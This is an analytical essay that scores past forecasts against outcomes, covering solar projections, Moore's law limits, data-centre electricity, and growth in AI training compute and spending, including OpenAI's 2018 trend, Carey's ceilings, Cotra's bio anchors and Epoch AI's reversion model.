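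A 2025 study of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 found that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but even its most ambitious scenarios greatly underestimated solar, according to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025). Total demand grows slowly, whereas solar grew exponentially. Anyone forecasting AI who uses a trusted agency's projection of electricity supply should therefore check which of its components are growing fast.

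The agency eventually changed its assumptions. Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* describes how it revised its assumed financing costs for wind and solar projects in 2020, then raised its growth forecast for both by another 25% a year later. *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) reports that the 2024 edition projects solar generation quadrupling by 2030. Critics trace the low projections back to 2002, but these shared much the same assumptions, so they are closer to one repeated error than to many independent ones.

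### The predicted ends of Moore's law

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his estimate of the doubling time to two years. The engineer Carver Mead, who gave Moore's law its name, was one of the first to calculate where it would end.

Hoeneisen and Mead (1972), in *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, asked how small a MOS transistor could get. This is a switch in which a voltage on one electrode, the gate, controls the current between two others. If those two are too close together, current flows between them even when the switch should be off. Adding more impurities to the silicon prevents this, but the gate then needs a stronger electric field, and a strong enough field destroys the thin oxide layer that insulates it. They put the smallest practical channel (the gap the current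 crosses) at about 0.15 micrometres long, allowing at most 10 to 100 million transistors per square centimetre. Chips at the time had about a thousandth as many, a gap of ten doublings. With the number doubling every year, the industry would reach the limit within a decade.

They got the size roughly right but were badly wrong about the date. By 2006 manufacturers had shrunk transistor dimensions below 0.1 micrometres and were making the Cell processor, with 234 million transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *Scaling of IC Process Design Rules Quantified*. At the highest density in Hoeneisen and Mead's range, that many transistors would cover 2.3 square centimetres, about the area of a large processor. Processors therefore took about three decades to reach that density. Moore's slower rate accounts for about ten of the extra years, because ten doublings at two years each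 take twenty years instead of ten.

Transistor density then kept rising. Hoeneisen and Mead had confined their claim to silicon transistors insulated with silicon dioxide, "as we know them today". TechRadar's *Moore's Law* recounts that engineers later changed the insulator and gate materials, and printed finer patterns with shorter wavelengths of light and repeated exposures. The 1972 limit may well be correct for the transistor Hoeneisen and Mead analysed, but manufacturers stopped making that type of transistor. An Intel vice-president told Scientific American that the industry had modified its technology every five or seven years for four decades.

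*VLSI Device Trends and Limitations* (1988) projected that the smallest feature on a chip, which had been shrinking by about 13% a year, would reach 0.1 micrometres around 2000. In the mid-1990s, according to the National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*, calculations put the shortest workable transistor channel at about the same length. Feature size and channel length differ slightly, but manufacturers had got below 0.1 micrometres by 2006, so the 1988 projection was at most about six years early, and manufacturers passed the limit calculated in the 1990s within little more than a decade.

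Other sceptics expected rising costs to end Moore's Law before physical limits did. According to Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law*, they pointed out in the mid-1990s that a new chip factory already cost at least a billion dollars. Companies kept paying for new factories, and the sceptics were wrong about transistor density. Cost may still slow progress, and Miller argues in *Are we reaching the limits of Moore’s Law* that rising costs are now the main danger, so the prediction remains open for cost per transistor.

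The warnings about clock speed came true. Hoeneisen and Mead had calculated that in circuits that use power only when they switch, heat would limit how fast transistors could run but not how densely they could be packed. For decades this hardly mattered, because smaller transistors needed proportionally less power, a pattern called Dennard scaling. That pattern ended in the mid-2000s, according to *Moore's law*, an archived encyclopedia article, and clock speeds then largely stopped rising while transistor counts kept growing. A popular version of Moore's law was that chip performance would double every 18 months because transistors would become both more numerous and faster. After the mid-2000s, designers had to get most of the improvement from adding transistors.

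The most successful prediction about transistor density was also the most modest, forecasting a slower rate within a few years rather than a halt. *Moore's law* (A Medley of Potpourri, 2014) reports that the 2010 update of the industry's shared technology roadmap forecast that growth would slow at the end of 2013, with transistor counts then doubling only every three years. Over six years, changing the doubling time from two years to three lowers the forecast from 8x to 4x. Chip designers have since reported that progress fell below Moore's pace from about 2010, and Intel's chief executive at the time accepted that it had slowed. The forecast came from companies that knew their own development plans, much as a demand planner knows about an upcoming promotion. The slowdown may also have begun before they published, which would have made it easier to forecast.

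Many well-informed people predicted the end of Moore's law too early because specialists know why the present design will fail but cannot yet know what will replace it. In an interview quoted by Physics World, Moore said he could never see further than the next couple of chip generations, and that there always seemed to be a wall after that. Companies also helped sustain the trend by turning predictions based on Moore's law into production goals, which made the predictions more likely to come true (Mollick, 2006). A trend that suppliers use as a target is therefore safer to extend than one that only outsiders have noticed.

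### Data-centre electricity

For data-centre electricity use, extending the trend gave worse estimates than bottom-up accounting. Nobody compiled official worldwide statistics, so analysts had to estimate even past use. AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) compares the two usual methods. Extrapolation scales up an older estimate in line with demand for data-centre services. Bottom-up accounting adds up the electricity that servers, storage, network equipment and cooling systems use.

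Masanet and colleagues (2020) found in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* that data centres worldwide used 205 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010, and about 1% of the world's electricity in both years, as Data Center Knowledge reported. Over the same period, compute instances, a measure of the applications running on servers, grew more than sixfold. Electricity per instance therefore fell by more than 80%, or about a fifth every year.

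The table shows how well three simple methods project 2018 electricity use from their 2010 figure of about 193 TWh. The second method uses the claim in several widely cited analyses that electricity use had doubled over a decade.

| Method | Estimate for 2018 | Log error |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with compute instances | 1,160 TWh | +0.75 |
| Doubles | 387 TWh | +0.28 |
| No change | 193 TWh | −0.03 |

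The first row allows for no improvement in efficiency, which makes it cruder than anything a careful analyst would publish. But the best forecast in the table is "no change", a benchmark that is far too weak for most AI series.

Companies had moved their computing out of old, inefficient server rooms and into large cloud facilities, and the equipment and cooling had improved. Bottom-up accounting captures these changes because it tracks each kind of equipment separately, while a trend in demand for computing leaves them out.

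The same efficiency gains would have made a forecast of computing based on a limit on electricity far too low. An analyst who correctly predicted in 2010 that data centres would get hardly any more electricity, and concluded that computing would hardly grow either, would have forecast only about a sixth of the actual amount of computing. Analysts who derive a ceiling on training compute from the supply of power must therefore also forecast how much computation each unit of electricity will provide.

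Masanet and colleagues were describing past years, so they had data that no forecaster could have had. Their results are good evidence that the extrapolations failed, and they explain why, but they cannot show whether a specialist in 2010 could have predicted the plateau.

Their figures are also disputed. *How much energy do data centers use* cites Ralph Hintemann's estimate of 400 TWh for 2020, about twice the 196 TWh it attributes to Masanet and colleagues. Its author helped to review 258 estimates from 46 publications and judged only these two groups' global models credible. The gap between the two estimates is larger than the error of the doubling claim in the table. If Hintemann's estimate is right, the extrapolations were less wrong than they look, although the comparison would also need a 2010 figure from his model.

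More extreme projections look too high under either estimate. Quartz described a 2017 projection that data centres would grow to more than a fifth of the world's energy use by 2030, and cited the new accounting as evidence that this was probably too high.

The plateau was unlikely to last indefinitely, because a company can move out of an inefficient server room only once. Masanet and colleagues expected good policy to sustain the efficiency gains in the near term. *Researchers have developed the most detailed model to date*, from Masanet's university department, the Bren School, cautioned industry and government against complacency. A trend fitted to Masanet and colleagues' figures for 2010 and 2018 has data-centre electricity use growing 0.7% a year, which would have been a poor guide to AI's power needs since 2024.

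## The 2018 training-compute trend and the cost ceilings set against it

In May 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold growth a year. Other analysts soon calculated when the money or the chips would run out at that rate, and most of their dates have now passed.

### A doubling every 3.4 months

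OpenAI's series runs from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that Google's DeepMind published in October 2017. It measures training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine performing a thousand trillion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI estimates that AlexNet needed about 0.006 petaflop/s-days and AlphaGo Zero about 300,000 times as much.

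Where a paper gave enough detail, the researchers counted a model's operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and assumed the chips ran at about a third of their top speed. They aimed for accuracy within a factor of 2 or 3, which is close enough for a series that spans more than five powers of ten.

Better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from using more of them at once. Until 2014 most results used one to eight GPUs, the graphics chips on which most AI models train. By 2016 large projects used 10 to 100, and new training methods then let researchers use many more. OpenAI expected cost to end the trend eventually, but it estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars, when the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. The company thought nobody should be confident that the trend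 would stop soon. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years.

In OpenAI's older data, the compute behind headline results doubled only about every two years from 1959 to 2012. The growth rate had therefore already changed abruptly once, which was a reason for caution. Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the new figures could also support a pessimistic forecast. If compute had grown faster than people thought, then each unit of it had achieved less than they thought, and the growth would be harder to sustain. On that reading, AI progress would slow fairly soon.

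### Carey's ceilings for a company and a government

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could afford to continue the trend. The calculation depends on the cost of the largest training run so far, the growth rate of that cost, and the most anyone would pay for a run.

Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. DeepMind's chief executive had said the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other projects used it too. The final run alone would also have cost about $35 million at public cloud prices, but Carey assumed that Google's internal costs were around a tenth of that.

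For the growth rate, he used a doubling time of 3.5 months, which means that compute grows tenfold every 0.97 years. Meanwhile computation was getting cheaper, by a factor of ten every 4 years over the long run or every 12 years on recent figures. If the price falls tenfold every p years, then

years for the cost of the largest run to grow tenfold = 1 / (1/0.97 − 1/p)

This gives 1.05 years when p is 12 and 1.28 years when p is 4. Carey got 1.13 and 1.39 because he treated 0.97, in a footnote, as the number of tenfold increases per year rather than the number of years per tenfold increase. Correcting the error makes his dates three to six months earlier.

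| Who pays | Ceiling on one run | Basis | Years until the trend gets there (Carey) | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large company | $20 billion | Yearly research budgets of Amazon and Google | 3.7 to 4.6 | 3.5 to 4.2 |
| The US government | $200 billion | 1% of GDP, as for the Manhattan Project | 4.9 to 6.0 | 4.5 to 5.5 |

Carey's figures imply that companies would become unable to afford the trend in 2022 or early 2023, and the government by the middle of 2024. Both ceilings are rough guesses, but raising either tenfold would extend the trend by little more than a year. Specialised chips that made computation another thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. That possibility accounts for the upper end of his overall estimate that the trend will end within 3.5 to 10 years.

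Carey said that these were upper bounds and that the trend might stop sooner, for instance if AI research proved less useful than people hoped. He thought Moore's law might let the largest runs keep growing slowly after the trend stopped, but he did not say how large they would be. Epoch AI's 2022 projection of training budgets reuses his method.

### Cost, chips and parallel training

Lohn and Musser (2022) examined the same problem three and a half years later in *AI and Compute*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. They identified three limits: the cost of training, the number of chips, and the difficulty of training one model on many chips at once. They thought the slowdown might already have begun.

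They priced compute at Google's rental rate for its TPUs, about $450 per petaflop/s-day if the chips always ran at top speed. At that price, the roughly 3,640 petaflop/s-days needed to train GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, would cost $1.65 million. They thought $4.6 million was probably closer to the true cost, since chips never run at top speed. OpenAI's trend implied 20,000 petaflop/s-days by the time GPT-3 was released and just over a million by the end of 2021, which would cost more than $450 million. They then extended the trend to find when a single training run would cost more than some famous projects.

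| A run on the trend would cost as much as | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| Everything the US produces in a year | US GDP | June 2026 |

Cheaper computation makes little difference to these dates. The last date would move to November 2026 if the price halved every four years, and to May 2027 if it halved every two years. Lohn and Musser thought even spending as much as the search for the Higgs boson cost was improbable in the near term, so they expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest.

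Their chip limit is based on Nvidia's sales. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips a year went into data centres and assumed that each would work for three years. By December 2025, a single run on the trend would need all of those chips for three years. The estimate of 35 million is certainly too high. It treats data centres' 37% share of Nvidia's revenue as their share of its chips, though data-centre chips cost far more than gaming chips. For comparison, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). But because compute on the trend doubles every 3.4 months, a tenth as many chips would bring the date forward by only 11 months.

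The limit on parallel training was harder to date. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, so engineers split each model across many chips, which had to keep exchanging results. One copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model announced in 2021, took up 280 GPUs. Lohn and Musser wrote that this communication between chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted whether transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3, could be split across many more chips than they already were.

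According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the growing number of chips in training clusters has probably been the biggest driver of compute growth since 2018. A separate Epoch AI analysis attributes 40% to 48% of the growth to this increase, depending on how many of the largest models the sample includes.

### The largest runs since AlexNet

OpenAI's trend had stopped holding at about the time OpenAI published it, long before Lohn and Musser wrote. A forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021), found that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. By 2021, a run that kept to the trend would have needed about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3.

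People disagreed for so long about whether the trend was continuing because the compute estimates were poor. An earlier forum calculation had put the training compute of AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II, at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which suggested that growth was roughly on track. The 2021 post put it at 2 × 10^23, and a commenter then corrected that to 6 × 10^22. Much of the gap came from a sentence in DeepMind's announcement that was ambiguous about how many chips each of the system's many players had used.

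The table lists some of the largest runs. The first two estimates use OpenAI's method, and the others come from Epoch AI. The growth rates are calculated from the estimates and the release dates.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | late 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 12x |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 1.3x |
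| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 4.5x |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.5x |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 4.3x |

Between the last two rows came xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, the first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10^26 FLOP.

In May 2024, Epoch AI fitted a trend to models that ranked in the top ten for training compute at their release. It found that growth slowed to about 4.2x a year around 2018. It left out AlphaGo Zero, along with its sibling AlphaGo Master, because most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went to simulating games to produce training data. Including both lowers the later rate to 3.3x, because they raise the starting point. Epoch AI's summary figure for recent growth is 4x to 5x a year.

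Epoch AI tentatively suggests that growth slowed because developers outgrew the hardware they had on hand. Early experiments were tiny compared with what that hardware could handle, so developers could scale up very quickly once they saw that larger models worked better. Under this explanation, training runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed big dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to get. If this is right, forecasters could not have predicted the date of the slowdown from Carey's ceilings or the world's supply of chips.

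In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of the largest language models had grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. It still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, but developers often keep their training compute secret, so the largest actual run may be much bigger. Even if nobody had trained anything bigger by September 2026, growth since GPT-3 would average about 3.3x a year, far more than falling chip prices alone could produce.

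### Scoring the forecasts at GPT-4

GPT-4's release in March 2023 is a good date for a test, because the trend was due to pass Carey's ceiling for a company just before it and the cost of the Higgs search two months after it. GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, though this is uncertain. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, estimated 1.4 to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP from OpenAI's stated spending of $100 million.

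The unadjusted trend's forecast depends on where the line starts. Lohn and Musser's line stood at just over a million petaflop/s-days at the end of 2021, or about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Over the 14.5 months to GPT-4's release, it doubles 4.25 times, a factor of 19, and reaches about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 85 times too high.

The forecast is much worse if it starts from AlphaGo Zero, which used 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Compute would double 19.1 times in the 65 months from October 2017, growing by a factor of about 560,000. That gives a forecast of about 9 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 4,500 times too high.

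Two forecasts with the same doubling time differ by a factor of more than 50 because AlphaGo Zero was far above the trend. Lohn and Musser's line, traced back to October 2017, passes through only about 35 petaflop/s-days. Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest observation usually gives better forecasts than starting from the fitted line, but it gives very poor ones when that observation is an outlier.

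We can also score Carey's ceiling if we assume that some company would spend the full $20 billion, which is 2,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero. Under his two rates of price decline, each dollar would have bought 2.5 or 15 times as much compute by March 2023. Multiplying AlphaGo Zero's compute by 2,000 and then by 2.5 or 15 gives a range of 0.8 × 10^27 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP. We compare this with the trend Carey used, in which compute doubles every 3.5 months from AlphaGo Zero's level in July 2018.

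| Forecast for March 2023 | FLOP | Log error |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero | 9 × 10^28 | +3.65 |
| Carey's version of the trend | 1.1 × 10^28 | +2.73 |
| Carey's $20 billion ceiling, all of it spent | 0.8 to 5 × 10^27 | +1.60 to +2.38 |
| Lohn and Musser's trendline | 1.7 × 10^27 | +1.93 |
| 6.9x a year from GPT-3 | 7 × 10^25 | +0.52 |
| 3.2x a year from GPT-3 | 8 × 10^24 | −0.41 |

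Carey's ceiling improves on his own version of the trend, with a forecast value added of +0.35 to +1.13, but the forecast is still at least 40 times too high. β, the ratio used for the demand planners, is between 0.13 and 0.41 when calculated with logarithms, so the cut was in the right direction but much too small.

The last two rows show how much of that success comes from a bad baseline. They use growth rates that Epoch AI calculated from models released before GPT-3, which were 3.2x a year for notable models in general and 6.9x for those near the frontier. Somebody could have made either forecast in mid-2020, but these rows have some benefit of hindsight because Epoch AI assembled the data and settled its definition of the frontier years later. Both forecasts were within a factor of about 3 of the outcome. Refitting the trend line would have improved accuracy far more than putting a ceiling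 on the old one.

### How much credit the limits deserve

Carey was right that the trend would end, and no training run is known to have exceeded his cost ceilings. But the ceilings do not explain why the trend ended. When growth slowed, the largest runs cost $10 million or less, about 1/2,000 of the company ceiling. GPT-4 cost about $100 million, and Grok 4 cost about $500 million, still only 1/40 of the ceiling. Even the chips and other hardware in Colossus, which can be used for many runs, cost less than the ceiling, at $7 billion.

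The $20 billion ceiling may itself be too low. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. That is the whole company's spending and covers far more than a single training run, but Carey also based his ceiling on whole research budgets, which have grown.

He also estimated the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years, a rough marker for what a machine might need to learn as much as an adult. His middling estimate was about 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which the trend would reach within 3.5 years. Seven years after his article, Grok 4 used slightly less than that. Readers who took the 3.5 years as a forecast, and ignored his warning that the trend might stop early, would have expected runs of that size at least twice as soon as they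 came.

Lohn and Musser did better on timing, since they wrote that the slowdown might already have begun. They based this on a comparison of the trend with recent data, which was good forecasting practice. GPT-3 fell below the trend line, and a planned model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) would have been about a year behind it. Their calculations about the Higgs search and the world's chips showed only that the trend could not continue much longer.

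Neither text gave a growth rate for the years after the break. Lohn and Musser expected compute to keep growing and the trend to "slow rather than end abruptly", which fits almost any rate below 11x a year. A reader might have assumed flat budgets, with compute growing only as fast as prices fell. Starting from GPT-3, with prices halving every two years, the forecast for March 2023 would have been 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 25 times too low. This forecast still beats the old trend, with a value added of +0.53, but does worse than the 6.9x baseline, with a value added of −0.88.

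To illustrate the cost of larger models, Lohn and Musser's brief imagined a GPT-4 with 100 times the parameters of GPT-3. It estimated that training this model would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and cost about $200 million. Both numbers are fairly close to later estimates for the real GPT-4, at about twice their size. The brief gave no date for the model and did not offer it as a forecast. The match was also partly luck, because developers had by then learned to train smaller models on more data, and reached that amount of compute with fewer parameters than the brief assumed. The next model in the illustration would have needed 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP and cost over $2 billion, whereas Grok 4 used slightly more compute at about a quarter of that cost.

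### A turn away from scale

Lohn and Musser predicted that after the trend ended, researchers would rely less on compute and more on better algorithms and specialised applications. Their examples were AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and needed only a few weeks on modest hardware, and OpenAI's decision to adapt GPT-3 for programming when people were waiting for GPT-4. Fourteen months after this prediction, OpenAI released GPT-4, which had used roughly 65 times as much compute as GPT-3.

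Lohn returned to the question at the end of 2023 with better data. For the largest runs, a line with a kink fitted far better than a straight one, which agrees with what Epoch AI found the next year. He also saw signs that the slowdown would continue. The gaps between OpenAI's numbered GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then to 1,000, each increase in compute was bringing a smaller improvement, and companies seemed more reluctant to spend. Yet from GPT-4 to Grok 4 the largest known run grew 25-fold in a little over two years, about 4x a year. Growth had dropped to a lower rate and then stayed there. It is easy to mistake a one-time drop in growth for a continuing slowdown, because the two look much the same soon after the drop.

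OpenAI's next models gave the prediction some support after all. The company released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August, and the later model probably took less compute to train. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. To keep that up, GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in training methods. In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Post-training then improves its answers and its skill at particular tasks, and until recently it used only about a hundredth as much compute. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason through problems, which made extra post-training far more useful. Developers could then get the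 same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training with $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million of pre-training with $2 million of the old kind.

This explains why OpenAI could manage with less compute, but a company with plenty of compute might have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got something better. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training a larger model takes more specially prepared data and more experiments, which use a lot of compute. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and had seen this as a disaster. So OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released that.

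The saving applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, since OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training was set to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A forecast of "training compute" could therefore look too high or too low for GPT-5, depending on whether experiments count.

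GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs kept growing about 5x a year. The two trends diverged because the largest models were no longer always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals. Lohn and Musser's prediction fits the best models of this period fairly well, but only from about 2024. Compute for the best models grew more slowly mainly because post-training had become a better use of each dollar, though shortages also played a part, since OpenAI had too little compute for all the experiments it might have wanted.

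Epoch AI expected the effect to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon match pre-training compute. After that, any further increase would have to raise the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, but Epoch AI's summary from later that month includes no compute figure for it.

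## Limits on spending: projections from 2020 to 2024 and what was spent

Carey's $20 billion ceiling was so far above actual training budgets that it gave little idea of how fast they would grow. Between 2020 and 2024, several forecasters projected the cost or compute of the largest training run year by year, and most assumed that growth would slow as money ran short. We can now check the early part of each projection against estimates for the largest runs of 2024 and 2025.

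### Forecasts of the largest training budget

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, of the foundation Open Philanthropy, published *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. Transformative AI means AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, mostly by comparison with the human brain, and when somebody could afford that much. She therefore had to forecast the most anyone would pay for a single training run.

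Hadshar lays out Cotra's reasoning in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra forecast that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, with $300 million as a conservative figure. Companies such as Google already had the money, and she expected several of them to risk a few hundred million dollars on experiments that brought in little revenue.

After 2025, she assumed that spending would double every two years, a rate she reached by working backwards from 2040. The leading companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash, and their shares were worth about ten times as much. They could perhaps borrow half of that value, so a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars looked possible by 2040. The whole project might cost two to ten times as much as its final training run, which left about $100 billion for the run. (Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion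 in 15 years actually takes a doubling time of 2.3 years.)

Her projection of spending on a single training run levels off at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which she assumed would grow 3% a year. She used the Manhattan and Apollo projects as a guide. Epoch AI puts the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of US GDP at its peak and NASA at 0.8% at the height of Apollo, both below her cap. Spending that doubles every two years from $1 billion would not reach the cap until the early 2040s. The cap therefore didn't affect her figure for 2025, which depended on how much companies would choose to spend.

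The most expensive known run of 2025 was probably Grok 4, which cost about $490 million to train, according to Epoch AI. Cotra's forecast was about twice that, a log error of +0.31. GPT-4.5 may have cost more. Epoch AI gives low and high estimates of the number of chips OpenAI used, the training time and the hourly cost per chip. Multiplying the low estimates gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives $1.2 billion.

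Cotra's $1 billion forecast was far below OpenAI's 2018 trend, though she thought the two were consistent. Doubling compute every 3.4 months would have raised the cost of a training run from $2 million in 2020 to about $100 billion in 2025, even if computation became four times cheaper. Against that trend, her forecast has a value added of about +2.0. A slower baseline, Epoch AI's later estimate of 2.4x growth a year, does better than her forecast but has the benefit of hindsight. It takes GPT-3's $4.6 million to about $425 million by July 2025.

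She was less accurate about the years in between. She thought it quite likely that a single training run would cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and $80 million by the end of 2021. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, quotes an estimate that Google's PaLM, a very large language model from 2022, cost about $9 million. Unless some company kept a much bigger run secret, spending started later than she expected and then caught up. In 2022, after technology shares had fallen, she thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 was a little less likely than she had before.

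Other forecasters expected far less spending. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, with a range of $10 million to $70 million. After that they expected spending to double only about every eight years. Many of them multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. Hadshar lists their reasons: training costs had stayed near $10 million for a few years, large companies were cutting costs, language models were short of data, and growth could not continue at its current pace for many more years.

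GPT-4 had probably exceeded the forecast already. OpenAI finished training it in 2022, and the final run alone cost about $50 million by the estimate Scharre uses. (The $100 million mentioned earlier is OpenAI's own figure, and Scharre thinks a total of about that size would include earlier runs and experiments.) GPT-4.5 probably finished training in September 2024, and the tournament's rules included unreleased models. Even the low estimate for that run, $130 million, is nearly four times the superforecasters' figure.

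When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures for spending, chip prices and algorithms into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Spending growth accounted for more of that change than any other input.

Cotra's own date now looks too late, mainly because she underestimated progress in algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, rates her as pretty close on companies' willingness to spend and on the price of computation. But she expected better algorithms to make each unit of compute about 1.3 times as effective every year, and the later estimate is about 3 times.

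### Epoch AI's reversion to Moore's law

In 2022 Epoch AI replaced Cotra's forecast of affordable compute with an extrapolation of past growth in training compute. Compute for AI training had doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and about every 6 months since. Epoch AI assumed that the fast growth would last some years and then slow to the older rate, because spending cannot grow much faster than the economy for long.

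To estimate how long it would last, the researchers repeated Carey's calculation with the 6-month doubling time.

| Scenario | Price of computation falls tenfold every | Extra years from specialised chips | Fast growth lasts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | very few | about 8 years | 0.75 |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | about 3 | about 12 years | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 years | about 6 | about 18 years | 0.05 |

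The weights are the researchers' best guesses, with three-quarters of the probability on the earliest slowdown. The weighted average is 9.3 years, so the reversion date falls around 2031.

Growth does not switch abruptly from one rate to the other on that date. Epoch AI mixes the two rates, with a weight w that shrinks over time:

growth rate in year t = (fast rate)^w × (slow rate)^(1 − w)

w = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2 × (R − 2022)²))

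Here R is the reversion date. The weight is 1 in 2022, which gives pure 6-month doubling, and it falls slowly at first and then faster. Epoch AI states that the weight is one half at the reversion date, but the printed formula gives 0.61. Compute would then double about every 9.6 months on that date, rather than the 11 months that a weight of one half would give. This small mistake makes the slowdown slightly gentler than the text describes.

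The researchers drew reversion dates at random from the weighted scenarios, resampled the past data to vary the growth rates, and simulated 10,000 paths. The median projection for 2025 was 10^25.90 FLOP, or about 8 × 10^25, with a range from 10^25.33 to 10^26.14. Grok-3, released in February 2025, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is nearly six times the median (a log error of −0.76) and more than three times the upper bound.

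Little of that error comes from the assumed slowdown. With a reversion date eight years away, w is still 0.93 in 2025, and the growth rate is about 8% below the fast rate. If that lower rate applies to all three years since 2022, as the printed formula implies, the reversion lowers the base-10 logarithm of the forecast by 0.14. If the rate changes gradually from year to year, the reduction is only about 0.05. The second reading fits Epoch AI's figure for 2030 better, but under either reading, the slowdown explains less than a fifth of the error. The adjustment's forecast value added is between −0.05 and −0.14.

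Most of the error came from the starting point. Working backwards from the median for 2025 gives a starting point of about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training that year, used more than ten times as much, and Scharre notes that it was an order of magnitude above the median trend for large models. Nobody outside OpenAI could have started from GPT-4 in early 2022, and doing so would have given 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for 2025, nearly three times too high.

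### Which day in 2025

Epoch AI's table gives a year without a month, and at these growth rates a few months make a large difference. The formula counts years from 2022, so "2025" could mean the start of the year. The next table is based on that reading and moves the projection forward at the average growth rate implied by Epoch AI's figures for 2025 and 2030. All values are base-10 logarithms of FLOP.

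| Date in 2025 | Largest released model with an estimate | Outcome | Projected median | Projected upper bound | Log error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Gemini Ultra | 25.70 | 25.90 | 26.14 | +0.20 |
| Mid-February | Grok-3 | 26.66 | 25.97 | 26.23 | −0.69 |
| Early July | Grok 4 | 26.70 | 26.19 | 26.49 | −0.51 |
| 31 December | Grok 4 | 26.70 | 26.45 | 26.81 | −0.25 |

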